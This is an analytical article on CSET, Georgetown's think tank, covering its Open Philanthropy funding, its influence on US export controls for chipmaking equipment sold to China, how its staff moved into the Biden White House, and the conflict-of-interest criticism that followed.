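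One reply is that China was already trying to replace foreign equipment with its own. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Chinese plan from September 2015 that aimed for half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines to be made domestically before 2020. Khan also argued that controls on equipment would slow China's engineers because they would have fewer foreign machines to take apart and fewer advanced factories to learn in.

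This answers only part of the objection, because Chinese toolmakers lacked more than ambition. In March 2021, CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* noted that they struggled to find chipmakers willing to test and refine their products. Controls gave chipmakers a reason to do so. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic equipment rose from about 10% of Chinese factories' purchases to 35% in the three years to 2025. The domestic share had passed 40% in etching and deposition, where Khan had thought China's prospects were better, but was only 18% in lithography. Yole Group, a market research company, put the lithography share below 5%. On either estimate, controls seem to have helped China's toolmakers most where the technology was easier to copy.

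### Advantage and safety

Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought officials confused technological superiority with safety. CSET's first chip brief was about how to preserve an advantage, which is in tension with that concern.

Khan did give safety reasons, writing in 2021 that China might use advanced chips in ways that started arms races. He proposed tracking sales of AI chips so that governments could cut off developers whose unsafe work might set off a race to the bottom, and he opposed controls with purely economic aims. But he expected democracies that controlled advanced chips to ensure that the resulting technologies were developed safely, whereas Danzig warned that the country in the lead can have accidents too. Khan was also willing to offer China looser controls in exchange for an end to its chip subsidies, rather than for cooperation on safety.

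### The policy that followed

In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) warned that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for cutting-edge chips (quoted in American Compass, 2022). The commission recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, particularly EUV and ArF immersion machines.

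Khan had proposed nearly the same thing two months earlier. Matheny sat on the commission, and CSET had already given it research on talent, so CSET plausibly influenced the recommendation, but the similarity does not show who persuaded whom. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, so some US officials evidently understood the value of lithography before CSET had published much about it.

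On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of equipment to Chinese factories making advanced chips, including processors at about 16 nm or below. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September.

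The rules on equipment resembled CSET's advice, but other parts of the policy did not. The United States acted before its allies, although CSET had repeatedly warned against acting alone. It also restricted the most powerful AI chips for buyers throughout China, whereas Khan had wanted sales for civilian use to continue. Khan later worked on semiconductors at the National Security Council, where he could bring his ideas into policymaking, but this does not prove that they determined the policy.

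### Has the forecast held up?

Khan predicted in 2019 that China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive photolithography industry within ten years. He cited a shortage of skilled workers, the difficulty of the technology and the advantages of established companies. The forecast runs to the end of 2029, and he did not define "competitive".

China has since made progress. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company, Aishengna, had delivered its first five immersion machines. According to Tom's Hardware, the machines can reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and reach 7 nm through multipatterning, which builds up a fine pattern from several exposures. Chinese chipmakers will use this year's machines for testing rather than volume production. Aishengna plans to make about 20 in 2027, but it still imports many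 critical parts from Japan. ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year and has an estimated 98.7% of the market.

China also has an EUV prototype, which produces light but has not yet made a chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published shortly before the deliveries, is the most careful estimate of what comes next. It estimated that China's best immersion prototype in 2025 roughly matched ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce a machine capable of 7 nm, and commercial 7 nm production began three years later. Adding those eight to 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The same method gives 2037 to 2039 for commercial EUV.

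These dates are based on the history of one company. China could be faster because its engineers know which designs worked and have recruited former ASML staff, and AI may speed up their research. The forecasters also thanked Khan for feedback, so their estimate is not fully independent of his. Khan's forecast still looks likely to hold, because five machines on trial do not amount to a competitive industry. It would be more doubtful if "competitive" meant only supplying Chinese factories that cannot buy from ASML.

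Chinese chip production is well past the 90 nm limit in Khan's brief. SMIC makes 7 nm chips by multipatterning on imported immersion machines. Between 2021 and 2024, China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet machines, a class that includes immersion machines. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expected China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines to be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which Huawei would package into AI chips. This is consistent with Khan's brief, which said the limit would apply only if the suppliers cut China off, and they never fully did. Khan and Flynn had also predicted that the Dutch ban on EUV would keep China from getting past 7 nm. That has mostly held. AI Futures Project found that SMIC was attempting 5 nm but apparently had not achieved a viable yield.

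The controls still have the gaps that let this happen. SMIC cannot legally buy new immersion machines from ASML, but some other Chinese factories can still import an older model, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that Chinese companies were buying such equipment aggressively. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched American controls, so advanced Chinese factories had access to allied tools, parts and servicing.

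In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, and stop suppliers from servicing the machines those companies already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to align their rules. The bill had not become law by the end of July 2026.

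## What followed Matheny's move to the White House?

CSET announced on 8 March 2021 that Matheny was joining President Joe Biden's staff, according to the Nextgov article *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments*. CSET's timeline dates the appointment to February, perhaps because he had accepted it by then.

MeriTalk listed three posts that Matheny held at once. He was coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), where the president's advisers coordinate foreign and defence policy across the government. He was also deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. His third post was deputy assistant to the president, a senior White House rank. The Wire China (2024) called him the "go-to guy" for making sure the administration understood how new technology affected national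 security.

Matheny's new job involved subjects he had already worked on. In his first days he was due to brief a roundtable chartered by Congress on the administration's outlook on science and technology issues involving China, according to CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021). The National Security Commission on AI had published its final report a week earlier, and FedScoop noted that Matheny would help oversee changes he had recommended as a commissioner.

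Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET's data science team, took over as interim director. CSET announced him as director in July.

### The funder stays

Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. In January 2021, shortly before he left, it gave CSET another $8 million and still described him as the center's leader. In August, five months after his departure, it added $38.92 million over three years, or about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the original grant.

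If Open Philanthropy did reconsider, it decided that CSET could manage without Matheny, but it published no reasoning. Its note on the August grant is a few sentences long and mentions neither Matheny nor his successor, whereas in 2019 it explained its case and its doubts at length.

Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that the new money was validation, because CSET's work had begun to affect policy. He was not neutral, but his account fits the funder's "hits-based" approach to risky grants.

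Published funding totals differ slightly. CSET announced in August 2021 that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a total of $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

| Count | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's three published grants | $55m + $8m + $38.92m | $101.92m |
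| The original grant plus the increase CSET announced | $55m + $42m | $97m |
| The same, plus the January 2021 grant | $55m + $8m + $42m | $105m |

The Examiner's figure therefore seems to leave out the January grant. The Hoya called the August money CSET's third round of funding, which suggests that January's $8 million was separate. This leaves a gap of about $3 million between the $42 million that CSET announced and the $38.92 million that Open Philanthropy recorded, which neither organization has publicly explained. The total was between $102 million and $105 million, depending on which figure is used.

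### How CSET measured its success

When CSET announced the money, it said it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. It said those citing its research included the White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and several think tanks.

In a review of its first three years, CSET said its experts had received a dozen invitations to testify at congressional hearings and had advised, at Congress's request, on parts of three defence and intelligence laws. It also said its findings on semiconductors had gone into the CHIPS for America Act, a law to support American chipmaking, and had contributed to the AI commission's final report.

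These figures show that officials were paying attention to CSET, which is an achievement for such a young think tank. But some of the citations came from bodies with ties to CSET. Matheny sat on the commission that cited it, and he and another former CSET employee already worked at the White House when it cited CSET's work on chip workers in June 2021. The Congressional Research Service's citations are more independent evidence. None of the measures shows whether officials made better decisions, which is what Open Philanthropy had wanted to pay for.

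### Who else went into government?

CSET counted 19 former staff and students who had moved into public service in its first three years. When Open Philanthropy made the first grant, it listed preparing people for "key roles within the policy community" among CSET's main goals.

Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, moved to the White House before Matheny did. Biden's transition team named him the NSC's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021, CSET reported. He had already served on the NSC staff under President Obama, so his White House ties predated CSET. He later became coordinator for technology and national security, Matheny's old NSC post, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*.

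Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's CyberAI program, worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*. The author's note in Abbey's listing for *The New Fire*, which he co-wrote, describes him as an assistant director at OSTP. He was also a director on the NSC staff before becoming the White House special adviser for AI, according to the host's introduction in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

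Saif Khan, the main author of CSET's work on chip equipment, joined the NSC as a director for technology and national security. He was later the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI, according to his profile at the Institute for Progress, the think tank where he now works. The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls, so Khan worked in the two places that mattered most for the policy he had proposed.

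Other CSET staff followed Matheny into government. Andrew Lohn was the NSC's director for emerging technology in 2023 and 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Andrew Lohn* (2026), and then returned to CSET, where he leads CyberAI. Andrew Imbrie advised the US ambassador to the United Nations on cyber policy and emerging technology, according to CSET's *Andrew Imbrie*, which gives no dates. CSET also ran its own government fellowships. Ryan Fedasiuk held one as an adviser on Chinese technology at the State Department, according to CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*, and Emily Weinstein held another at the Commerce Department, according to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein*.

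Buchanan told Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Three of the five people he named, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan himself, came from CSET. They spent 2021 and 2022 getting the October 2022 export controls into place. Buchanan said that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave them "a lot of rope" while most of the government was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

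This is much better evidence of CSET's influence than the resemblance between its reports and the rules, though it is one participant's account and he has an interest in his own group's importance. He also said that the proposal had to pass a long review by several agencies, and that his own view, which he called "maximalist", did not fully prevail. One official told him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory but "what we're doing here is practice."

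Some of them also seem to have moved away from CSET's advice while in government. CSET had insisted on acting with allies. Buchanan later said that a more aggressive option would have been to use American law to block foreign chipmaking equipment instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. He said he would have liked to do more, faster. According to Buchanan, Matheny asked about similar openings: "How many other things like this are out there?" The administration later did something similar with biological equipment, but Buchanan knew of nothing else as important as chips.

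### Who paid them?

Some of these moves relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities, nonprofits and certain other organisations lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time. The employee does government work but stays on the home institution's payroll. The government gets specialists it would struggle to hire, and they can return to their old jobs afterwards.

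Matheny used the act to bring in Buchanan, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost of his work, not Open Philanthropy, whose money the university's think tank relied on.

Less is public about the others. Khan went to the NSC on loan from Georgetown, and Lohn went under a personnel agreement with CSET, according to his CSET biography, *Andrew Lohn*. Neither man's biography mentions reimbursement. Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown $246,564 in December 2021 and $239,061 the next year for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, according to its *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)*. Open Philanthropy did not name the fellow or say where the fellow worked.

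The government keeps poor track of such loans. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, told Congress in 2022 that the program had advantages but that the government's personnel office lacked the data to know how often agencies used it. Critics could therefore point to a lack of transparency whether or not anyone had done anything wrong.

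### The critics

The dispute began in October 2023 with a Politico article by Brendan Bordelon about what its headline called a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers. Lazzaro (2023) summarised it for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. Critics in the Politico article feared that the fellows would draw Washington's attention to the long-term risks of AI and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

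Lazzaro noted that the arrangement was legal and that large companies had other ways to exert influence. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy committed to CSET from 2019 to 2025.

A similar complaint concerned the Horizon Institute, a separate nonprofit that places fellows in government. One critic said the AI industry was inserting its own people into Congress to write AI laws. Horizon replied that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

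In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote about the matter to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. In his letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he observed that Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies a lot of work and that they had met their early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI work. He suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work, and he asked for a list of those staff within two weeks.

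Cruz cited a press report that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was paying the salaries of fellows at the NSC, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". He had not shown this, because Moskovitz is an investor and philanthropist, and funding a nonprofit is different from acting for an AI company. Cruz's argument about the 150 hires was also a guess, as his wording ("the answer may be") made clear. His request for the list was better justified, since agencies did not have to report these assignments to the personnel office.

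The critics Politico cited feared that the fellows would delay regulation of technology companies, while Cruz feared that they would bring in heavy regulation that protected the largest companies.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

The Washington Examiner made the most specific charge against CSET's former staff in April 2026. Moskovitz was a major investor in the first funding round of the AI developer Anthropic, which raised $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. Moskovitz, whose money supported CSET, therefore also had a financial interest in a company that favoured a policy CSET's former staff had helped put in place.

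The Examiner added that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", without naming the rule. Readers could wrongly take this to mean the October 2022 controls on China. In May 2025, the administration withdrew the "diffusion rule", which Biden's officials had issued that January to limit sales of AI chips to most of the world. Withdrawing it did not repeal the earlier controls.

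Buchanan replied that he had worked throughout his career to ensure that the United States led in AI and that the technology was safe. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The dates support him on one important point, since Khan and Buchanan had both taken their positions before Moskovitz put money into Anthropic. Khan published his first brief on chip equipment in December 2019. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. Anthropic's founders did influence Buchanan, but through their research. He told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal had come from a 2020 paper in which Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic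 worked out mathematically how AI improves with more computing power.

But an official can have a conflict of interest even if his views never change. Buchanan was on leave from a university whose think tank depended on Moskovitz's money, and he worked on rules that could affect the value of Moskovitz's investment. That link is indirect, and the federal reimbursement of Buchanan's salary weakens it further, but the public could reasonably want to know about it. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

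The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's views. It wrote that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that some critics think this gives the preferences of the wealthy more weight in policy debates. This criticism is stronger than the one about Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly for sharing its aims, and its money then gave him and his colleagues the time and data to become the experts a new administration would want to hire. Murdick's firewall between donors and research could protect what CSET wrote, but it could not offset the advantage CSET's staff had over equally able analysts without a billionaire's funding.

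### Later posts

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and in July became president and chief executive of RAND, a much larger research organisation. The dispute continued after he joined RAND. In September 2024 Cruz asked him to explain RAND's part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Open Philanthropy also continued to back him, giving RAND $2.5 million in 2025 for him to spend at his discretion. He was still chief executive in April 2026, when the Examiner asked RAND for his comments.

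Murdick led CSET until 2 September 2025, when Helen Toner succeeded him as interim executive director (CSET, 2025). Georgetown has since dropped "interim" from her title (Georgetown Tech & Society, *Helen Toner*).
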